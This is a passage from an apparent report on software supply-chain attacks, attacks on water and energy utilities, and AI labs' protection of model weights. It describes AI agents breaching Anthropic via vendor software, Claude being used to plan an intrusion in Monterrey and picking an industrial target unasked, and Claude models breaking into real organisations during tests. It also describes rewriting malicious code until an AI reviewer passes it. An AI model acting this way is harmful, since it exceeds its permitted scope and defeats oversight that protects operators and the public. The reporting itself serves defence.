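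The other 99.4% escaped mostly because the attackers weren't interested in them or didn't have time. A future attacker could use AI agents to search all 18,000 networks. But every further intrusion raises the risk that somebody notices, and the attackers had good reason to stay hidden.

The security company FireEye, one of the victims, exposed the operation in December 2020, more than eight months after the first tampered update. FireEye had failed to keep the attackers out, but it caught them by monitoring its own network. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a new phone to an employee's account.

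### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a small open-source program for compressing data, and nearly every version of Linux includes it. For years Lasse Collin maintained it unpaid in his spare time. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, which nobody has traced to real people, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to accept help. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was a hobby. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions.

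In February 2024 one of those versions contained a hidden back door. On some Linux systems it would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door by accident. While measuring a database's speed, he noticed that logins to his test machine took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the first malicious release. By then the back door had reached only test versions of Linux and a few versions that adopt new software very quickly. If nobody had noticed it for another few months, it would probably have been on a large share of the world's servers.

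Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. The two and a half years of preparation suggest a state, but the work needed only one good programmer part of the time, which a criminal gang could afford. Like a false hire, Jia Tan did the job well before doing any harm, but open-source projects hold no interviews and run no background checks. AI could also greatly reduce the work involved by letting one person send helpful improvements to hundreds of projects under different names.

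Freund could trace the problem only because the code was public, as supporters of open source point out. But he started looking because of a half-second delay, which a more careful back door might not have caused.

### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 a startup called Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral had been working under Anthropic's programme for rewarding outsiders who report security flaws. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US government's short-lived cost-cutting office, had founded the startup earlier that year to sell AI-based security.

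Cathedral's AI agents got in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies for administration and sales. Cathedral says the agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in. But Anthropic says Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). The 12 hours therefore cover only the successful part of the attack, as Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out.

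The two companies agree that the agents got in and disagree about most of the rest.

| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Less than 12 hours | Several days |
| What the agents reached | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models | A "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records |
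| How serious it was | A "wake-up call for every company in America" | Cathedral exaggerated what it meant for national security |
| Whether Cathedral followed the rules | It looked at as little data as possible, in line with good research practice | Its method was "unusual and out of scope", and it didn't disclose everything it had done |

Anthropic says the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, and press accounts of Cathedral's draft report don't mention any of these. Anthropic also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day (Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). That statement doesn't specify how much the monitoring missed, and Anthropic hasn't said how long the agents had been inside when it first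 noticed them.

凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it, and that it told federal officials and found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. Neither Anthropic nor the startup that reported breaching it has named the vendors, so the public can't tell how many of the vendors' other customers were exposed (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026).

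Both companies have an interest in how the story is told. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack and has contracts with three federal agencies, while Anthropic's customers trust it with their data. The closest thing to an outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI coding company Cognition, who read the draft report for The Washington Post. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. He also called connected third-party software an enormous problem for everyone, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026).

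The argument about the rules has practical consequences. Logan Graham, who leads cybersecurity at Anthropic, called the method out of scope because it relied on flaws in several other companies' products. A company can give outsiders permission to attack its own systems but not another company's. Reward programmes therefore tend to leave out the connections between a company and its suppliers, which real attackers can still target. A week after the news came out, OpenAI announced that it was hiring Cathedral to attack its defences.

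The agents seem to have got past the outer defences but not those around the weights. Anthropic's own software kept them out for several days, and the access they gained through the vendors didn't lead them to the weights. Supporters of a small, separate core would predict this result. But nobody has said whether Cathedral tried to reach the weights once it was inside, so those inner defences may not have been tested. A state could also have stayed inside for months instead of writing a report.

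Researchers discuss their ideas in Slack and in meetings, so software that seems peripheral to protecting model weights may be important for protecting those ideas. A foreign intelligence service could also use salary records to find employees who earn less than their colleagues and might accept an offer.

### Packages and data vendors in 2026

Axios is a free library that programs use to send requests over the web. Developers and their machines download it more than 100 million times a week. In late March 2026 attackers took over a lead maintainer's account and published malicious versions, and security experts have blamed North Korea, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. The malicious versions stayed online for about three hours, CPO Magazine reports. At the usual rate, that is enough time for about 1.8 million downloads, though many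 of them would have been an older version.

One of those machines belonged to OpenAI. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that an automated process for signing OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version, because a setting accepted new versions automatically, however recent they were. The process had access to the certificate that proves an app comes from OpenAI. A thief with that certificate could have made malware look like ChatGPT and used it to attack OpenAI's own customers. OpenAI concluded from the order of events that the attackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

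OpenAI then began changing its computers' settings to refuse very new packages, which it knew would stop this kind of attack. About six weeks later, attackers tampered with another popular library, TanStack, and infected two employees' devices. OpenAI is one of the world's richest startups, but it hadn't yet applied the new settings to those devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, so it had to replace certificates again. It found no sign that the attackers had reached user data or its intellectual property.

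Labs also depend on companies that prepare their training data. Mercor, which hires experts to write and check such data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach in early April (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers got in through a tampered version of LiteLLM, another open-source library. Meta suspended its work with Mercor while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*). The breach may have exposed some of the labs' training methods, because preparing a lab's data reveals a good deal about what the lab is trying to teach its models.

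This breach may have led to another. Later in April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group used details of Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor to guess where to find the model online. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems, and said its own systems weren't affected (SC Media, *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*).

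If Bloomberg's account is right, a weakness in a free software library exposed a data company, and that breach gave a group access to one of the most closely restricted AI models in the world. Nobody stole the weights, and the group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks. But Anthropic's restrictions failed to keep unauthorised users out.

Suppliers can cause security incidents even when no one is attacking. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during security tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

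### What the defences would have caught

The simplest defence is a list of every component in a program, which specialists call a software bill of materials. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a logging library used in a huge number of Java programs, and many companies spent weeks finding out where they used it. A list would have cut that search to minutes. But a list helps only after somebody has found the problem. It would not have protected SolarWinds' customers, who already knew that they had Orion.

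Reproducible builds could have exposed the SolarWinds attack much earlier. Developers set up their tools so that the same source code always produces exactly the same file, and a second party builds the program separately and compares the two files. The malicious version of SolarWinds' Orion software would not have matched a clean build from the same source. The second build has to run on a machine the attackers don't control. If the source code is private, as Orion's is, the maker has to run that build itself or let somebody else see the code.

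The same defence would have done much less against XZ Utils. Part of the back door was in the package of source code that Jia Tan released but not in the project's public repository. Two people building from the package would have produced identical programs, both containing the back door. Comparing the package with the repository would have revealed a difference, but such packages often contain extra files for good reasons, so a reviewer might not have found it suspicious.

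Waiting before installing a new version, as OpenAI now wants its computers to do, works well against attacks that somebody else discovers quickly.

| Attack | Time from malicious release to exposure | Would waiting a week have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | About 3 hours | Yes |
| XZ Utils | 34 days | No |
| SolarWinds | More than 8 months | No |

Waiting a week to install updates also conflicts with the advice to install security fixes as fast as possible, which matters more as AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit a published flaw. A company can make an exception for urgent fixes, but then an attacker will label a tampered version urgent. The delay helps only if somebody examines the new version during that week, because otherwise every customer installs the same malware a week later.

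Connecting fewer outside services reduces a company's risk even from attacks that nobody recognises. Suppose a company has connected 300 services to its systems, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a serious breach in a year. The chance of at least one breach that year is 78%, compared with 14% for 30 services. The company can also limit what each remaining service can read, so that a break-in at the payroll provider doesn't expose engineers' messages. The drawback of removing services is that staff lose tools they wanted. Anthropic turned the affected software back on once the vendors had fixed it.

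Hardly any company has time to check every update to every library it uses, but an AI model could, and it could also compare each release with the public repository. That comparison might well have revealed the extra material in XZ. But an attacker can run the same model on malicious code and keep rewriting the code until the model finds nothing wrong, so passing the review is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A review of Orion's source code would have found nothing, because the malicious file appeared only during the build.

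AI may be more useful for noticing what malicious code does after installation, which is roughly how FireEye caught the SolarWinds attackers. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman says AI now sorts almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person sees them. AI can also investigate the many alerts about minor oddities, such as a newly registered phone, that a busy team would ignore.

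### Chips and clouds

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train advanced AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading ones. A few cloud companies run most of the data centres. A lab can replace a software library it distrusts, but it has few other suppliers to choose from when it needs 100,000 chips.

Attackers have compromised hardware before it reached the buyer. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe NSA staff opening parcels of network equipment on their way to foreign customers, installing surveillance devices and resealing the boxes. In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Israel had secretly built and sold to Hezbollah exploded in Lebanon, killing at least a dozen people and injuring thousands. According to later reports, Hezbollah had put some of the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing.

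Inspecting chips is even harder. In 2023 researchers in Bochum, Germany, photographed four kinds of chip with an electron microscope and compared the pictures with design files in which they had planted 40 changes. They found 37 of the changes, but the method destroys the chip. All three misses were on the most modern of the four kinds, and today's AI chips have much smaller parts.

Suppose a lab buys 100,000 chips and an attacker has altered ten of them. Inspecting a chip destroys it but always reveals an alteration. If the lab inspects 300 chips chosen at random, it has about a 3% chance of finding an altered one. For a 95% chance, it would have to inspect about 26,000, which would cost $780 million at $30,000 each. If the attacker altered the design itself, every chip would carry the change, so inspecting one would be enough. But the lab would need an unaltered copy of the design to compare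 it with, and the design belongs to the chip maker.

Cloud companies are easier to monitor, but their security isn't much easier to verify. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department. The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, partly because it had paid extra for detailed logs. When a US government review board called the breach preventable, Microsoft still couldn't say how the hackers had got the key. A lab could use confidential computing to keep its cloud provider from reading its data, but it would then depend even more on the maker of the chip that encrypts it.

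A lab can't fully verify its suppliers, but it can sometimes use one supplier's product to check another's. A compiler, for example, turns source code into a program a computer can run. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the operating system Unix, described how a compiler can add a back door to everything it builds, including later versions of itself, while its own source code looks clean. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this. He builds the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to build the same source code again, and compares the final output with the original compiler. If the two files are identical, the original has no hidden back door, unless both compilers carry the same one.

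A lab could check for sabotaged chips by running part of a calculation on chips from two companies, though small differences in rounding make the results hard to compare. This check wouldn't reveal a chip that leaks data. To limit leaks, the lab could use a device from another company to cap the data leaving the building, so a compromised chip would still have to get the model's weights past that device. Products from different companies are less independent than they seem if TSMC makes the chips in both.

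## Whether small infrastructure operators can be defended

Many water utilities can't afford a security specialist. In July 2026 attackers got into the controllers of water systems across the United States, and US intelligence agencies think the attackers were Iranian. Chris Hughes, one of two people who run the water and sewage systems in Cavendish, Vermont, told NPR it was scary to be "the only door" between the Iranians and the town's water (McLaughlin, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026).

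Most American water systems are small. The CyberScoop opinion article *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026) says about 45,000 serve 3,300 people or fewer. Another 4,500 medium-sized and 450 large systems serve most of the population, bringing the total to about 50,000. News reports often give a total of more than 150,000 because they also count places with their own supply, such as schools and campsites.

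### Old equipment and few staff

Utilities expect a controller to work for decades. Mike Searight, former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told NPR that they can't update one whenever they like because the manufacturer has to certify the update, the plant may have to stop while staff install it, and sometimes no update exists. A large utility can test an update on a spare controller first, but a town with one treatment plant has to risk its only water supply. If the update fails at night, the same two people have to get the plant working again.

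Small staffs also help explain why so many controllers are connected to the internet. One operator may look after wells, pumps and tanks several miles apart, and a cheap cellular modem lets the operator check them from home. Sometimes a contractor installs the modem and nobody at the utility records it. In an alert on 30 July, CISA (2026) warned that routine security scans may miss such modems, so even well-run utilities should look for them.

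Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) reports 4,148 Rockwell devices, 4,117 Siemens controllers of a single series and 2,072 Schneider Electric devices that anyone on the internet could find on the day of the count. Censys, which scans the internet, counted devices by maker, not by owner, so many of them may not be used in water systems.

Some utilities forgo the convenience of connecting their control systems to the internet. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which supplies water to about 135,000 people, has kept its system off the internet, although several people have advised its utilities director to connect it. This largely protected the city in July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026).

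### The attacks of July 2026

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported intrusions at several water and energy systems beginning shortly after the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February. American agencies warned in April that hackers linked to Iran were exploiting industrial controllers, and updated the warning on 22 July. Within a week, water utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks to the FBI.

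The attackers targeted controllers they could reach directly from the internet, including some that still had their factory password. They changed the passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor the equipment and in some cases couldn't control it, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). At least one organisation also found altered controller programs at several sites. An altered program is more worrying than a changed password because it can keep running a pump wrongly after the operator regains access.

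In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, staff found that the well supplying the water tower had stopped working properly. They took that system offline, restored a backup and had the plant running again 90 minutes later, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). The tower usually holds two days' water, so nobody lost service. In Plymouth, a larger Minnesota city, the attackers reached controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. The city disconnected the controllers and ran the equipment by hand.

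Elsewhere, utilities reported flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Some told residents to boil their water. Michigan counted attacks on nine systems but said all were operating "safely", according to AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

The known size of the campaign has since grown. By 10 August, officials said it had reached at least a dozen states, with at least 30 affected systems in Minnesota alone. CISA confirmed that more than 100 U.S. water utilities were targeted in July, and saw no significant disruption to water service (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*). In December, McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* that the attackers had compromised hundreds of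 American water facilities and thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, couldn't recall another attack that had disrupted so many targets at once, though even 500 facilities would be only 1% of the 50,000.

The US government hasn't formally blamed anyone for the attacks. Two people familiar with the matter told reporters that intelligence agencies are confident Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was responsible but still disagree about which of its groups carried them out. President Trump said he didn't think it was Iran and blamed the states, and one of the two sources thought officials might be reluctant to contradict him. No Iranian group has claimed responsibility.

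The FBI and EPA notice doesn't mention AI, and an attacker who finds a controller with its factory password hardly needs AI's help. The campaign, which one expert described to NPR as opportunistic, also shows that a state doesn't always behave like a determined attacker. Chris Harris, who heads the Arkansas Rural Water Association, said that towns of 300 people don't expect Iran to care about them and "don't realize that they're attacking whatever they can." Being better protected than other towns does help against an attacker like that.

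### A British generator

Also in July, hackers linked to Iran forced a British generator offline for four days, the Telegraph reported on 22 August. The government confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a small generator but didn't publicly blame Iran. Energy minister Michael Shanks called the generator "tiny" and said nobody had lost power, according to Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026). Officials still briefed the heads of energy companies that Monday on protecting their sites, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*.

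Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks has "medium confidence" that the same attackers were behind the American and British incidents, as Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*. This is an outsider's guess, since the public doesn't know what kind of plant was attacked, which devices the hackers reached or whether they used AI.

Losing one small generator doesn't matter to the grid, but losing hundreds at once might. In August 2019, Britain lost about 1,900 megawatts of generation in quick succession after a lightning strike, and about a million customers lost power. An attacker would have to switch off 190 generators of 10 megawatts each to cut the same amount of generation. That was hard when each site needed its own team of hackers, but it is easier if many sites share the same controllers and installer. NESO, which runs Britain's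 electricity system, has warned that attackers will probably exploit gaps as the energy sector changes. It cites Poland, where attackers tried to disrupt the energy system through small, scattered power sources in December 2025.

### Attacks in which AI is known to have helped

On 19 August, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that unidentified attackers were using AI to write scripts that targeted Siemens controllers. The scripts looked like ordinary monitoring tools and could read and change a controller's data. The attackers were interested mainly in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. They relied on known flaws, weak passwords and controllers exposed to the internet.

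The agencies think the attackers were probably exploring targets and refining their tools to cause disruption later. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing" the skill and time needed to write such scripts. Greig (2026) reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* that Brian Proctor called the activity the first half of an attack and said the second half then takes little effort. Proctor runs Frenos, which sells security testing and ran the test of whether AI models could plan attacks on industrial plants.

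The same attackers may have been involved in both these scripts and the July attacks, and some reports treat the scripts as part of those attacks. But at the end of July the FBI had seen the lock-outs only on Rockwell controllers. The advisory is therefore good evidence that attackers use AI to prepare, but weak evidence that AI caused the outages in Minnesota.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* gives the fullest account of AI in an attack on a utility. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several government organisations in Mexico and, in January, into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. Dragos examined more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

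The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the stolen data. The main tool was a 17,000-line program. While exploring the office network, Claude found a server that passed data between the offices and the industrial equipment. Nobody had told it to look for industrial systems, and the attacker showed no real knowledge of them. Claude worked out what the server was for, identified it as a valuable target, read the maker's documentation, and drew up lists of likely passwords, which it then tried in bulk.

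None of them worked, and Dragos found no further sign that the attacker had got into the industrial network. A single password was apparently all that stopped him. The lists combined factory defaults with passwords based on what he knew about the utility, so the real one must have been neither. Even a very capable AI can't do much about a password that somebody chose at random. Twelve random letters allow

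26¹² ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁶

possibilities, so an attacker who tries a million of them has about one chance in 95 billion.

It was still a narrow escape, since the attacker might have found another way through with more time. Dragos concludes that utilities also need to monitor their industrial networks. This is good advice, though Dragos sells such monitoring. The company says it has not yet seen AI disrupt infrastructure by itself.

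In late November, Switzerland became the latest country to report attacks of this kind. Its cybersecurity agency registered five attacks by AI agents within a few days, and four succeeded (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ добрался до критической инфраструктуры. Швейцария впервые официально признала успешные взломы*). Three of the five targeted infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded. The authorities haven't named the victims. They reported no serious disruption, and there is no sign the attackers reached industrial controls. The agency cited Artex, the program the FBI has warned about, as an example of the type of tool the attackers used. It also said the number of such tools available online had nearly doubled since October.

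| Attack | What the attackers reached | Known role of AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US water systems, July 2026 | Controllers | None reported | Low pressure, flooding, manual operation |
| British generator, July 2026 | Not public | None reported | Four days offline, nobody lost power |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Controllers exposed to the internet | Wrote the scripts | Probably preparation, no outage reported |
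| Monterrey, January 2026 | Office network | Planned the attack, wrote the tools, chose the industrial target | Data theft |
| Switzerland, November 2026 | Computer systems of two infrastructure operators | Agents carried out the attacks | No serious disruption |

Two of these cases had physical effects and three involved AI, but none is reported to have had both. This is weak evidence that AI isn't yet important in attacks on utilities, because a victim sees commands arriving at a controller and usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote them. Dragos knows so much about Monterrey only because Gambit found the attacker's files. The attackers in July could have used AI without anyone else knowing.

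### Access kept for later

Unlike the July attackers, who wanted people to notice, a Chinese group that American officials call Volt Typhoon gets into infrastructure networks and stays there quietly. It apparently does this so that China could disrupt the networks during a conflict, for example over Taiwan. In late 2022 Microsoft detected an intrusion at a water system in Guam, which has important American bases, and US agencies later traced the intrusion to China.

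American agencies said in February 2024 that the hacking group Volt Typhoon had kept its access to some networks for at least five years. It mostly uses stolen logins and the tools that come with the operating system, so antivirus software has little to detect. Its victims include small operators such as the electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The group was in that utility's network for more than 300 days, and the utility learned of the intrusion from an FBI phone call in November 2023.

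Attacks on infrastructure rarely cause outages, but that doesn't show that it is safe from an intruder who is waiting for a war. If he causes no outages in peacetime, a year without outages is just as likely whether he is inside 500 utilities or none.

Searching for him can. Suppose investigators check 100 utilities chosen at random, with a method that finds a hidden intruder half the time. If 5% of utilities had one, the chance of finding nothing would be

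(1 − 0.05 × 0.5)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8%,

so a clean result would be fairly good evidence that the true share is lower. State officials told NPR that they still have a lot of work to do before they can see into local systems and hunt for intruders.

An attacker can lose hidden access when a utility replaces equipment or changes passwords, even if the utility doesn't know he was there. If he loses a fifth of his footholds each year and gains no new ones, he has a third of them left after five years. Those may reach only the office network, which limits their use. The danger is that he could use all his remaining footholds on the same day. Manual operation limited the damage in Minnesota, as it had in Ukraine, but a state's few specialists can't help hundreds of towns at once.

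### The rule that the EPA withdrew

In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates American drinking water, told states to work with local officials to find weaknesses that hackers could exploit in water systems, and to plan how to fix them. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, arguing that the EPA had exceeded its authority, hadn't asked for public comment, and was imposing costs on small towns. Industry groups sued too. A federal appeals court halted the rule, and the EPA withdrew it.

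In July 2026 the attackers hit a water utility in Arkansas. Gus Serino, a former engineer at the Massachusetts Water Resources Authority, told reporters that the rule would have removed "most of the low-hanging fruit" at no great expense. He is probably right about the kind of weakness the attackers used, but nobody can know whether the utility would have fixed that weakness in time.

Indiana, Maryland and New York have recently passed their own laws requiring water systems to assess cybersecurity risks, and authorities know of no victims of the July campaign in any of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If the attackers had hit 12 of the 50 states at random, the chance of missing all three would have been

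(38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 43%.

The experience of pipeline operators suggests that regulation can work if companies help to write it. Operators objected that the first rules issued after the attack on Colonial Pipeline were too prescriptive, and the government revised them with the industry's help. Trump has kept the revised rules despite his order to cut regulation.

The American Water Works Association, one of the industry groups that sued the EPA, now also wants minimum security requirements. It backs a bill that would have an independent body write them under EPA oversight. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff have proposed a different bill, which would set stricter standards for some utilities than for others and provide $600 million a year for water security.

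### What help would cost

The federal government has cut its own cybersecurity staff and hasn't sought to renew security grants to states. It has offered voluntary help instead. On 31 August it launched Project Watershed 250, in which 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, give Texas water utilities free security services for six months (Sabin, 2026, *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*). Governor Greg Abbott said at the launch that Texas water systems were under constant attack, though public reports of the July attacks don't name Texas among the affected states. The White House had been planning the project for months before those attacks.

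The White House plans to extend its water cybersecurity pilot to other sectors (DiMolfetta, *White House plans to take water cyber pilot into other sectors*, 2026). In late November it also announced a coordinated effort across the government to protect the country's critical infrastructure (The White House, *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure*, 2026).

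AI companies are offering small operators their tools. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a programme that gives water and grid operators, local governments and small banks access to AI that can review old code, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes. OpenAI had already offered help to the states and utilities attacked in July. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out that many operators also need more workers who understand the physical equipment. An AI may find 12 flaws in a town's pump controller, but somebody still has to decide whether it is safe to stop the pump. Chismon's warning that defensive AI can break the service it protects applies especially to these operators.

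Volunteers from the hacking conference DEF CON visit rural utilities through a programme called Project Franklin. Its leader, Jake Braun, says philanthropy can't pay for it forever and wants the federal government to take over the funding.

The Klobuchar–Schiff bill would provide far more money than any of these, but $600 million a year divided among 50,000 systems is $12,000 each. If a security engineer costs $150,000 a year, that would pay for 4,000 engineers, or one for every 12 or 13 systems. To raise $12,000 itself, a town of 300 people would need $40 from each resident, while a city of a million would need about a cent from each.

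Fixing the most basic problems would be cheaper. The CyberScoop article, citing a senator's press release, says about 80% of American water systems lack basic protections, which would be 40,000 systems. If a team of two can visit one system a week, take its controllers off the open internet, change the passwords and save a clean backup, the job would take 800 team-years at 50 visits a year, or 160 teams working for five years. Wages would total about $240 million, less than half of what the bill would spend in one year. Travel and new equipment would add to this, and somebody would have to return later to check the systems.

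Lee, of Dragos, suggested that officials ask the public to pay 15 cents more on their water bills. If he meant 15 cents a month and 100 million households paid it, that would raise $180 million a year. He doubts that politicians will ask, even after another attack.

### Better attackers and the same budgets

Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, wrote after the July attacks, "The threat is geopolitical, while the defense is municipal." AI probably makes this mismatch worse. Attackers used to have to obtain a controller or study its manuals before they could do much with it, but now they can ask a model how it works. They benefit from each better model immediately, while a utility benefits only if it has the staff to act on what the model finds, and it may have to wait for next year's budget to hire them.

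The usual reply is that basic measures would have stopped most known attacks. This is hard to dispute for July, when the attackers used exposed controllers. The Siemens advisory describes much the same weaknesses. At Monterrey, a password that wasn't on the list apparently stopped the attack. According to the Swiss agency, AI mainly speeds up familiar methods, such as finding weak passwords and missing updates.

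But the attacks people know about are mostly the crude ones. Basic measures would have made Volt Typhoon's work harder, but a group that logs in with a real employee's password can get past many of them. Utilities have also been told to take basic measures before. After the July attacks, Harris's association urged its members in Arkansas to take exposed controllers offline, and he isn't sure how many did.

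Some basic measures will also hold up better than others as AI improves. The Swiss agency now recommends installing critical fixes on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. A utility that has to wait for the manufacturer and then stop the plant will be too slow, and will fall further behind attackers each year. Taking the controller off the internet will still work, because even a better attack script can't reach a device that isn't connected. A random password and a pump that staff can run by hand will also remain useful. A town with little money should probably spend it on these three measures first. They won't keep out a state that is willing to bribe the contractor, but Braham's tower held two days of water and its staff needed only 90 minutes.

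Contractors and manufacturers could improve security the most for the money. The FBI and EPA noticed that third parties had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which may have let the attackers reuse a method that had worked. An installer who leaves the same weakness in 100 towns can fix it in all of them, and finding that installer is easier than persuading 100 town councils. Easterly wants manufacturers to build controllers with secure settings from the start, so that small-town operators don't have to be security experts. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords in new consumer gadgets since April 2024, but the ban doesn't cover industrial controllers. Even a good rule for new equipment would work slowly. If utilities keep each controller for 25 years and so replace 4% a year, 60% of the old ones will still be in use after ten years.

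## Whether AI labs will pay for the security they would need

A leading AI lab can afford far better security than a town of 300 people. It may still not buy enough to stop the most capable states, because it would pay the full cost of that security while other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft. The leading labs have paid for defences against criminals, but Anthropic says its own would not stop a state that targeted it.

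### What the labs say they can stop

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". By this it meant criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded three groups:

- state programmes that specifically target the company
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone with lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access

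The last group includes the employees who could most easily steal the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders with real access, so Anthropic isn't claiming to meet all of SL3.

Anthropic again left states and sophisticated insiders out of scope in its next report, in August. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company said that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. It listed ten protective measures, including a cap on outgoing data and a second employee's approval for access to the weights. It redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. Redacting the caveats makes sense if attackers might read the report, but it means outsiders cannot judge how well the measures work.

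The other two leading labs made vaguer or lower commitments in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which is enough to stop a lone professional attacker, for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and Nevo criticised it for this. Google DeepMind recommended SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, but described its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if other developers adopted them too. Nevo found that OpenAI had made no commitment to "any concrete security measures, benchmarks, or processes", even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. OpenAI also kept the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

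### Promises that became conditional

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company has since weakened its security promises twice.

In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders it claimed the standard would stop. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that the standard mainly had to keep large numbers of people from getting help with biological weapons. It said those people were more likely to trick the model into helping than to steal it, and that few employees were able to steal it.

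In February 2026 the company rewrote the whole policy. In the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. But it writes of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." What it does promise depends on its competitors:

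| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have a comparable model | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors at the frontier clearly have strong protections | To match them, and to delay until it does |
| One competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

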